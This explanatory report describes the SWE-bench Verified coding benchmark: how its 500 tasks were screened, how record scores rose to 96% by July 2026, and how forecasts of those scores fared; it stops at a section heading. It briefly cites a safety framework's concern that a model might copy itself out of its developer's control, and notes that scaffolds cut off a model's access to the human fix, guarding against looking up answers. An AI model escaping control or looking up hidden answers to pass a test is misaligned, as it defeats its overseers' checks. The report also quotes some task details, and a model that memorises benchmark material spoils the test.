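# SWE-bench Verified: its August 2024 release and its use as a target for AI coding forecasts

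## What is SWE-bench Verified, and why did OpenAI make it?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of 500 tasks for testing AI systems that write software. Each task is a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project. OpenAI released it on 13 August 2024 with the researchers who had built the larger SWE-bench the year before. A system's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. AI companies began quoting this score when they launched models, and forecasters began predicting it. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

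### One task from start to finish

The tasks in SWE-bench come from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs there by opening an "issue". A developer can then submit a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, which often includes new tests along with the fix. Tests are short programs that check whether the code works. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that a project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

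One task later included in SWE-bench Verified comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. The issue describes a crash in the function `kernS` on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` and includes the few lines of code that trigger it. The model gets this text and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. It does not get the pull request, the discussion around it or the tests. Across SWE-bench, the average issue has 195 words and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. The model's answer is a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

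Grading is automatic, and nobody reads the code. The evaluation software applies the model's patch and runs two kinds of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix, called the gold patch, is applied. For the SymPy task, one of these tests checks that `kernS` turns the offending text into the correct expression. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch is applied, so they catch patches that break something that already worked. The task counts as solved only if every test of both kinds passes, with no partial credit. The model's patch doesn't have to resemble the gold patch.

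A system's score, or resolved rate, is the percentage of tasks it solves in this way. The word "system" matters, because a language model on its own only produces text. It needs a scaffold: software around the model that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Scores also depend on how many answers the grader accepts. Pass@1 grades one submitted answer per task, while pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k answers passes. OpenAI treats pass@1 as the main measure, on the ground that a working engineer also has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will judge it. (Laboratories often run each task several times and average the results. That is still pass@1, only with less noise.)

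### A coding test for a safety policy

The work came from OpenAI's Preparedness team, which measures whether the company's models are becoming dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four kinds of risk to track: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from Low to Critical. Autonomy was on the list because a model would need it to copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources.

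Coding first appeared in the criteria at the Medium level. A model reached Medium autonomy if it could robustly carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, or if, with basic scaffolding, it could "execute well-specified coding tasks on a standalone, toy, or handcrafted repository". OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower after safety measures, and could continue developing one only if it rated High or lower. Medium was therefore the last level before restrictions on release. The framework also committed OpenAI to forecasting risks so that safeguards would be ready in time. A test that underestimated a model's coding ability would have made both the rating and the forecast unreliable.

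SWE-bench scores seemed to understate models' abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for its main model of that year, listed a SWE-bench score of 19% under model autonomy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other 81% of tasks were solvable. The policy referred to well-specified tasks, but many SWE-bench tasks were not well specified. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), concluded that the benchmark was "systematically underestimating" what models could do.

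The new set served its purpose, but only briefly. In January 2025 OpenAI rated its o3-mini model Medium for autonomy because of the model's result on SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*. By April 2025, about eight months after the benchmark's release, a second version of the framework was in force that no longer tracked model autonomy. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* lists the three tracked categories as biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

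### Why correct answers failed

OpenAI found three defects in SWE-bench that lowered models' scores. Some tests were so specific, or so loosely related to the issue, that they rejected correct solutions. Some issues were too vague to tell what a solution should do. The software environments for the tests were also hard to set up reliably, so tests could fail even when the model's solution was correct.

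OpenAI's worked example is a task called scikit-learn-14520, from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user filed an issue saying that `TfidfVectorizer`, one of the library's text-processing tools, accepts a setting named `copy` and then ignores it. The user pointed to the two relevant lines of code and ended by asking whether they had missed something, so it is unclear whether the behavior is a bug or intended. If it is a bug, the obvious fix is to make the setting work.

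The library's developers instead declared the setting obsolete, and the hidden test passes only if the code raises a "deprecation warning" (a notice that a feature will be removed) whose text matches theirs. That text begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and then names the later version in which support will end. The issue doesn't mention a warning. The developers settled on the wording in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see. An engineer who made `copy` work would fail this test, as would one who guessed that a warning was wanted but phrased it differently.

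Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) noticed the same thing at about the same time. For *Agentless*, they read all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection that the SWE-bench team had made for quick testing. In 10.0% of the tasks, the issue lacked information that a solver would need, such as the exact name of a new function or the exact text of an error message. Another 5.0% contained a misleading suggestion for the fix. They also found that 4.3% of the tasks were made easier because the issue text contained the gold patch itself.

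OpenAI and the SWE-bench team addressed the unreliable environments by moving the grading into Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. The SWE-bench project's news page dates the containerised version to 27 June 2024. Some problems remained, and OpenAI evaluated o3-mini on only the 477 of the 500 tasks that it had managed to validate on its own infrastructure.

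### The screening

OpenAI used human reviewers to find vague issues and unfair tests. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks to use as an entrance test. OpenAI then had 93 software developers experienced in Python, all of whom had to pass the test, review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Three developers judged each task separately.

The form annotators filled in, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, told them to read only the main text of the issue and imagine having to solve it without being able to ask questions. They then looked at the gold patch and the tests and judged whether every reasonable solution would pass. They rated the issue and the tests separately, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

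| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution requires | Cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some blanks, but a sensible reading exists | May miss some unusual solutions |
| 2 | Vague; unclear what a solution would look like | May miss perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or about something else |

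The instructions give scikit-learn-14520 as an example, rated 2 for its issue text and 3 for its tests. Annotators also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours learning the codebase, and they could flag any other serious problem.

OpenAI kept the harshest of the three annotators' labels for how vague each task's issue was and for how unfair its tests were. It removed the task if either of those labels was 2 or 3, or if someone had flagged another major problem, so a single annotator could rule a task out. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had vague issues and 61.1% had unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. The first two figures add up to 99.4%, so at least 31.1% of all the tasks must have had both problems.

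The remaining 31.7% of the 1,699 tasks comes to about 539. OpenAI wanted 500, so it included as many as it could of the tasks estimated to take more than an hour and drew the rest at random from the shorter ones.

The 68.3% figure probably overstates how much of SWE-bench was broken. OpenAI said its own filter was probably "overzealous", and its annotators often disagreed. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, calculated the annotators' agreement from OpenAI's published labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They got 0.24 for the clarity of issues and 0.41 for the fairness of tests, below the usual minimum of about 0.67 for trusting such labels. When seven software engineering researchers, including four of the paper's authors, applied the same rules to 840 tasks from another collection, their agreement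 was no higher. When annotators disagree this much, letting any one of three veto a task removes many that the other two would have kept. This was still a sensible choice for OpenAI, which had tasks to spare and wanted to be confident in the ones it kept, but it took an estimated 2,265 hours of engineers' time.

The form was one-sided in a way that matters more for later scores. Its question about tests, under the heading "False Negatives", was about whether good solutions might fail. It had no direct question about whether bad solutions might pass, or whether the issue gave the answer away. Annotators could note these problems under "other issues", but the screening was mainly for faults that make scores too low.

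### The 500 tasks

Most of the tasks are short. According to OpenAI, annotators estimated that 196 would take under 15 minutes and 45 would take more than an hour, which leaves 259 in between. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a later paper from the SWE-bench team, gives the share of tasks in each time range for the final set and for the 1,699 tasks before screening. Its share for the shortest range works out to 194 tasks, two fewer than OpenAI's count. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for the research group Epoch AI, adds the average size of the gold patches.

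| Estimated time | Before screening | SWE-bench Verified | Lines changed in gold patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% (3 tasks) | – |

Screening out unfair tasks also removed most of the long ones. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks were estimated to take more than an hour. OpenAI included every long task it could, so the 45 in the final set must be all that passed the screening, or roughly one in eight. More than one in three of the shorter tasks passed. Presumably a bigger change has more details that the tests can be too strict about.

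The people who assigned the time labels estimated them without doing the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had engineers solve six of the tasks. Four tasks labelled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and two labelled "1 to 4 hours" took between two and three hours. Six tasks are too few to correct the labels, but they are enough reason not to take the labels literally.

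Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for 46% of the 500 tasks, up from 37% of the original SWE-bench (850 of 2,294). Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 231 tasks from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx, 34 from Matplotlib and 32 from scikit-learn. The other seven projects share the remaining 84, with just one from Flask. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests.

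### GPT-4o's launch score

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified with several open-source scaffolds. The model scored highest, 33.2%, with Agentless, which Xia and colleagues built. It had scored 16% with Agentless on the original SWE-bench.

Agentless takes the model through fixed steps to pick the suspicious files, narrow them down to functions and then to lines, write candidate patches, and choose among them. To choose, it runs the project's existing tests and some new ones that the model has written to reproduce the bug, then takes the most common patch among those that do best. In the version that Xia and colleagues described later in 2024, the model drafts 40 patches per task and submits one. OpenAI reported a single run, but a single run of such a scaffold may include dozens of drafts. On SWE-bench Lite, Agentless with GPT-4o solved 96 of the 300 tasks but would have solved 126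 if any of its 40 drafts had counted, which illustrates the gap between pass@1 and pass@k.

The 33.2% score is a fair but rather rough starting point for measuring progress, because it depends on the choice of scaffold and on chance. GPT-4o scored about 23% on SWE-bench Verified with a different scaffold, SWE-agent, and Xia and colleagues later reported 38.8% for GPT-4o with their own. On 500 tasks, a score near one third also has a standard error of about two percentage points.

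OpenAI checked whether the score had doubled merely because the new set was easier. The overall score is an average of the scores within each band of difficulty, weighted by each band's share of the tasks. If screening had only swapped hard tasks for easy ones, the shares would have changed but the scores within each band would have stayed the same. OpenAI saw roughly that pattern when it compared SWE-bench with SWE-bench Lite. From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified, however, the average score across all the scaffolds rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which hold the most tasks. We would expect this if every band had contained impossible tasks and the screening had removed them.

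The published shares of tasks by difficulty give a rough limit on how much the easier mix could have raised GPT-4o's score. The increase would be largest if GPT-4o had solved only tasks of under 15 minutes on SWE-bench. Those tasks make up 24.5% of the old set and 38.8% of the new one, so the change in mix would have raised its score from 16% to 16 × 38.8 / 24.5, or about 25%. At least 8 of the 17 points gained must therefore have another source, most likely the removal of unfair tasks.

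A similar calculation shows that some of the discarded tasks were solvable. If GPT-4o solves 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that survived the screening, those tasks account for only about 10.5 of its original 16 percentage points. The other 5.5 must come from the discarded tasks, so GPT-4o was solving around 8% of those.

OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the new set. It covered only a narrow part of what Medium autonomy meant, so other tests had to supplement it. Because outsiders kept improving scaffolds, a model's score could rise after its release even if the model didn't change. For example, GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. OpenAI also expected a typical human engineer to score below 100%, since the time estimates assume someone who does find the solution, but it published no human score. The tasks were also fixed and public. The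 issues, codebases and gold patches had been on GitHub for years, and OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text were likely to have seen them, a problem known as contamination, which its annotators had not screened for.

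## How did scores rise from 33% to above 90%?

The record score rose from GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024 to 96.0% in July 2026. The table lists the records as developers published them, in launch announcements through the end of 2025 and in system cards after that. System cards are the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany new models. The last column gives scores with parallel attempts, where a system generates several answers to a task and picks one to submit without seeing the hidden tests.

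| Date | Model | Score | With parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 33.2% | – |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (Anthropic) | 49.0% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI), announced but not released | 71.7% | – |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 62.3% | 70.3% |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.5% | – |
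| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 74.9% | – |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 80.9% | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), limited access | 93.9% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 95.5% and 95.0% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 96.0% | – |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below o3 but is in the table because customers could use it immediately. OpenAI didn't release o3 until April 2025, and the released version scored 69.1%, slightly below the version it had announced.

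### The climb

The first big gain came with a simpler scaffold. Agentless had taken GPT-4o through fixed steps, but Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet little more than a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and let the model choose each step. In December 2024, the top score on the public leaderboard, where outside teams submit their own systems, reportedly rose from about 55% to 62%. That same month, OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

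The public leaderboard lagged behind the companies' announcements. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 forum post comparing a set of forecasts with events, recalled that the leaderboard's best score in early April 2025 was 65.4%. Three months later, the benchmark's own team scored 65% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of 100 lines of Python, according to the news list on the SWE-bench website. Such a simple scaffold nearly matched the best score from April, so the newer models could probably do much of what had previously required elaborate scaffolds.

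Progress then slowed. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out within days of each other in August 2025, with scores 0.4 points apart. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% in November. The next two contenders, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% and 80.6% in February 2026. Three models from two companies were now within 0.3 points of each other, so it was reasonable to suspect that the benchmark had a ceiling just above 80%.

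On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported a score of 93.9%, the first above 90%. The model was not on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes it as a "gated research preview" for launch partners such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation and for over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

The models available to ordinary customers improved less that spring. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, according to the technology site All Things How, which cites Anthropic's system card. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored 88.6%. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first generally available Claude model to score above 90%. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stricter safeguards, which pass some requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with those safeguards on, which may explain why the scores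 of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by half a point.

The next table tracks the best score for a released model, without parallel attempts, over half-years ending in February and August, because the benchmark came out in August. There are fewer points left to gain as scores approach 100%, so the last column shows the percentage fall in the number of failed tasks from the previous record.

| Half-year ending | Record at the end | Points gained | Fall in failed tasks |
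|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 62.3% | 29.1 | 44% |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | 12.6 | 33% |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | 6.0 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 96.0% | 15.1 | 79% |

Both columns show the slowdown and the recovery, but the recovery is much larger in the second. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 95 of the 500 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 failed about 20.

The timing of the slowdown depends on when o3's score is counted. If it is counted from the day of the announcement, the record rose 38.5 points in the first half-year and only 3.2 in the second. On that count, nearly all the early progress came in 2024, and the record rose just 9.2 points between December 2024 and November 2025. The fast rise in 2026 appears either way.

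### Why the scores are not like for like

These scores come from different test setups, and the setup alone can change a score by several points. Even a comparison table in a single system card mixes setups, because developers generally copy competitors' figures from the competitors' own publications.

Parallel attempts make the largest difference. Anthropic generated several patches, discarded those that broke the project's existing tests, and had a separate scoring model choose among the rest. This added 7.5 points to Claude Sonnet 4's score and 4.8 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Progress also looks slower when measured with parallel attempts. Between May and September 2025, the Sonnet line gained 1.8 points with parallel attempts and 4.5 with single attempts. Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% with parallel attempts, which is higher than the 80.9% Opus 4.5 scored two months later when it set the single-attempt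 record.

Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* disagreed about whether such scores should count. One objected that Anthropic had not said how many attempts it used, so the computing bill might exceed the cost of a human engineer, and that a scoring model might work less well outside the dozen projects in the benchmark. The post's author replied that the benchmark measures capability, not cost, and that no amount of money would have bought such a score a year earlier. Both points are fair, since what AI can do at all is a separate question from what it is worth using for. For a trend line, it matters more to use one kind of score throughout. GPT-4o's 33.2%, in the first row of the record table, may belong in the parallel column because it was achieved with Agentless, which can draft dozens of patches before submitting one. Moving it there would make the rise in single-attempt scores slightly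 larger than it looks.

Developers have also tested on different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because the others did not run reliably on their computers. Anthropic used all 500 for later releases. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means it solved about 357. Its score on all 500 would have been between 71.5%, if it had failed the other 23, and 76.1%, if it had solved them. Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% is within that range, so the published scores don't show which of the two models was ahead in August 2025.

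Epoch AI runs its own tests on 484 of the 500 tasks. It estimates that leaving out the other 16 could make a model's score at most 3.2 points too high, which would happen if the model solved all the included tasks and none of the excluded ones. The effect may be smaller in practice. Of the 16 excluded tasks, 11 had each been solved in at least one of the SWE-bench team's own runs, and for GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, leaving out all 16 changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

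Scores also depend heavily on the setup around the model. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, its software environments and its limits on how much text a model may process, then retested key models. Their scores rose significantly although the models had not changed, and Epoch AI's default chart now excludes results from before the upgrade. Epoch AI's scaffold shows the model its remaining budget after each step. It also cuts off internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that came after the issue, so that the model can't look up the human fix.

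The SWE-bench team's "bash only" setup gives the fairest comparison between models. Every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with the same instructions and works mainly by typing commands into bash, a standard command line. This is now the team's default view of SWE-bench Verified. In the February 2026 results that Willison reproduces, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. Gemini 3 Flash and the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 both scored 75.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6%, and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's best entry, scored 72.8%.

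Opus 4.5 and 4.6 thus scored 4.1 and 5.2 points below Anthropic's own figures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.4 points below. A common setup is fair in that it tests every model under the same conditions, but it leaves out any gain from a scaffold the developer has fitted to its model, which customers may well use. It also makes the slowdown of late 2025 look milder. The team's best result rose by about 12 points between July 2025 and February 2026, while the developers' single-attempt record rose by 8. This comparison is rough because mini-SWE-agent also changed. It had about 9,000 lines of Python by February, according to Willison.

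For its 2026 records, Anthropic ran its models at maximum reasoning effort and averaged five trials, whereas OpenAI had reported a single run for GPT-4o. Mythos Preview also cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but the top scores are still very close. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 differ by half a point, or two or three tasks, which is too few to rank them.

None of this comes close to explaining the whole rise. The largest adjustment here is 8 points, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's parallel attempts, and the record rose by almost 63. The setup matters most for the period between August 2025 and February 2026, when the record moved by only 6 points and a change of scaffold could move a score nearly as far. (Flawed tasks and contamination affect what a score means under any setup.)

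### From headline figure to omission

Developers adopted the benchmark quickly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which announced that the company was dropping the test, says the benchmark had become "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases". Anthropic put SWE-bench first among the individual capability tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and listed SWE-bench Verified first in the summary table for Claude Mythos Preview.

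The score was useful for announcing new models because it was a single percentage, it was based on real software projects, and for most of 2025 a new model could be expected to beat the last one by a few points. This also gave companies a reason to choose the setup that gave their model the highest score, which is another reason to be cautious about small leads between competitors.

SWE-bench Verified had a smaller role in risk assessments, and that role is harder to trace. The clearest case is still o3-mini's Medium rating for model autonomy. OpenAI soon dropped that risk category, but in its February 2026 notice it still called tracking and forecasting coding ability an important part of its Preparedness Framework. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists SWE-bench under general capabilities and notes that many of the abilities in that chapter are also relevant to safety.

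After OpenAI stopped reporting the score, Anthropic had no SWE-bench Verified result to list for GPT-5.4 in April 2026 or for GPT-5.5 in June. Anthropic also gave the benchmark less prominence over five months. In June its summary table still included the benchmark, but below SWE-bench Pro, the harder test that OpenAI had recommended instead. In July Anthropic reported the record 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in one line of the text and left the benchmark out of the summary table.

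By 1 September, Anthropic had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports three other versions of SWE-bench and gives no reason for dropping this one. The likely reason is saturation, since only about 20 tasks were left to solve and a new model could score only slightly higher than the last.

According to the same card, Anthropic now relies on three kinds of evidence to judge whether a model could automate AI research: internal measures of how much the model speeds up the company's own work, a list of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, and outside testing by METR. The card also adds coding tests with far longer tasks. One is FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 engineering and research projects from the company Proximal, on which the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours at a time. Fable 5.1 scored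 0.57 out of 1, the highest of the models Proximal tested.

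## What did forecasters predict, and how close were they?

People began predicting SWE-bench Verified scores three days after the benchmark came out, in *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The website AI Digest ran the largest survey, and *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) summarised the answers. Traders bet on the same question in *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* on Manifold, a prediction market where the prices of bets serve as probabilities.

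Three other predictions came from outside these sites. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated from earlier models' results. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a prediction in AI 2027, its scenario of very fast AI progress, and graded its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

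| Forecast | Date | Forecasters | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, date of 75% | Opened August 2024 | 9 | July 2025 | May to September 2025, depending on which scores count |
| Metaculus, date of 90% | Opened September 2024 | 15 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
| Amodei, Lex Fridman Podcast | Late 2024 | 1 | 90% in 10 to 12 months | 77% to 81% |
| AI Digest survey, Binksmith and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 421 | 88% at end of 2025 | 80.9% |
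| Metaculus, survey's question | Early count | 5 | 79.8% at end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Metaculus, Harvard group's question | February 2025 | 10 | 94.2% at end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Manifold, survey's question | February 2025 | 15 | 58% chance of 85% or more at end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Manifold, separate market | 2025 | 17 | 85.4% at end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, strong scaffold | February 2025 | Statistical model | 85–87% in January 2026 | 80.9% |
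| Pimpale and colleagues, simple scaffold | February 2025 | Statistical model | 54–55% in January 2026 | About 77% |
| AI 2027, AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Scenario team | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Most predictions for 2025 were 4 to 13 points too high. The Metaculus questions were small and community-run, so their medians are weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

### The end of 2025

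AI Digest kept its survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Respondents were inclined to expect fast progress, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

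The forecasters' median prediction for the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the outcome was 80.9%. The same people forecast four other benchmarks, and their median was too low on every one, so general over-optimism doesn't explain the miss. The error was tiny on two of them. On Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks, they predicted 62% and the result was 82%.

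Some respondents said their forecasts were high because the tasks suited reasoning models. Others noted that AI companies were working hard to raise this score. Some also argued that benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening near the top. o3 had scored 71.7%, which seemed to put SWE-bench Verified on the steep part of the curve and suggested a score close to 90% within a year.

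Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and found the shortfall "slightly puzzling". It doubted that faulty tasks had capped scores at 80%, because it estimated that 5–10% of tasks were faulty and the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. It thought the models might still not be good enough, or the shortfall might be due to chance. Either way, it saw little reason for forecasters as a group to change their views.

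That judgement has held up well. Claude Mythos Preview's score on 7 April 2026 ruled out a ceiling at 80%, and the record passed the survey's forecast of 88% about 14 weeks after the deadline. The 14-week delay is probably a better measure of the forecast's error than the seven-point gap, since one release could move the record by 13 points.

The respondents also had different starting points. AI Digest's form at first gave 55% as the best existing score, and its reference figures were updated several weeks into the survey. Epoch AI found that some of the lower predictions seemed to start from 55%. The actual rise was 78% of the rise implied by the median forecast if both are measured from 55%, but only 56% if they are measured from o3's 71.7%.

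Two Metaculus questions with the same deadline show how much a small group's median depends on who is in the group. Five people forecast on a copy of the survey's question, and their median was 79.8%. A later estimate on that question was 81.8%. Both figures were within about a point of the outcome, though five people can easily be right by luck. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran the other question for eight days in February 2025. Its ten forecasters had a median of 94.2%, and their combined forecast gave only a 25% chance of a score below 90.5%. Another question in the series, about a score of 97.5%, had one forecaster when Metaculus annulled it in November 2024.

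Manifold's odds moved towards the right answer during the year. The February prices come from a version of the market that used real prize money, which closed early when Manifold shut down that part of its business. The later prices come from the play-money version, so part of the change may reflect different traders.

| Best score by end of 2025 | Manifold, 12 February 2025 | Manifold, later in 2025 |
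|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 19% | 5% |
| 75–85% (correct) | 24% | 59% |
| 85–90% | 29% | 31% |
| 90–100% | 29% | 5% |

Some traders had doubts early in 2025. One pointed out that the top score on the public leaderboard had not improved for over two months. Another thought that engineers could reach 75% within a couple of months without any new model, and that further gains would depend on how many tasks were faulty. In this trader's view, scores would probably pass 90% if 3% of tasks were faulty, but probably not if 7% were. Traders in the separate market in the first table remained more optimistic, putting 54% on a score between 85% and 95%.

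### Which scores count

Forecasting questions have resolution rules, conditions fixed in advance that decide the outcome. AI Digest's rules, which Manifold reproduced, allowed any scaffold as long as the AI system had no unfair advantage over a human engineer. The system's computing could not cost more than the engineer's wages. AI Digest could adjust or disqualify a score if there was evidence that contamination had raised it substantially.

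The rules excluded pass@k scores, which take the best of k attempts, for much the same reason that OpenAI prefers pass@1. Binksmith and colleagues therefore excluded o3's announced 71.7%, which they classed as pass@5. That left 62% as the record at the end of 2024, so respondents who extrapolated from o3's score started almost ten percentage points above the highest eligible score.

The rules are less clear about parallel attempts. The ban on pass@k doesn't cover them, since the system submits only one answer, but the limit on computing costs might. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues gave the record as 70%, which was probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% with parallel attempts. The final figure of 80.9%, however, was a single-attempt score, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 82.0% with parallel attempts. Both scores fall in Manifold's 75–85% range and below the survey's median, so counting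 parallel attempts would not have changed either comparison.

Manifold's separate market had looser rules. It required a public announcement, the standard test method and a single system "not an ensemble of different approaches", but it set no limit on cost and had no clause on contamination. Two questions that sound identical can therefore have different answers, and forecasters who read only the title may be predicting a different outcome from the one the rules define.

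### AI 2027 and its starting point

AI 2027, published on 3 April 2025, forecast in a footnote that "mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified". The footnote did not include an exact date or a starting score, and readers soon disagreed about both.

In *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, wingspan (2025) put the best score at 65% when AI 2027 was published and 75% in July 2025, half of the predicted rise. Lifland, a co-author of both AI 2027 and the AI Digest report, replied that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, but accepted that the middle of the period was also a natural reading. Another commenter listed possible starting scores, from 62.4% for a single attempt on the leaderboard to 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with parallel attempts.

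When the AI Futures Project graded the forecast, it used a starting score of 72% and a final score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress "surprisingly slow". How slow depends on the starting score:

| Scores compared | Start | August 2025 | Actual gain | Gain needed for 85% | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's figures | 72% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 13.0 | 19% |
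| Single attempts | 62.4% | 74.5% | 12.1 | 22.6 | 54% |
| Parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 9.9 | 14.7 | 67% |

The 72% appears to be o3's 71.7%, rounded up. If so, the 19% compares a score that AI Digest classed as the best of five attempts with a later score from single attempts, which makes progress look slower than it was. The other two rows compare similar kinds of scores, so a fair estimate is that scores rose by between half and two-thirds of the predicted gain. This is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate that its quantitative measures overall were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

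Another way to grade the forecast is by time, which requires no starting score. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by the end of August, about five months after its publication. The first published single-attempt record above 85% was Mythos Preview's, which came just over twelve months after the scenario's publication. By this measure, progress was about 40% as fast as predicted.

The forecast was fairly reasonable when it was made. A commenter on wingspan's post calculated that successive Claude Sonnet models had gained about 3.5 points a month from June 2024 to May 2025, a pace that would have reached 83% by the end of August. Progress then slowed, and the next Sonnet model, released in September, scored 77.2%.

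wingspan suggested that if the early milestones took twice as long as predicted, the whole scenario might too, which would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029. Lifland agreed that the results pointed to slightly longer timelines but thought this leaned too heavily on a few early data points. His caution was sensible. The forecast for one summer depended on which models happened to come out before September, as wingspan also acknowledged.

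### Extrapolating from earlier models

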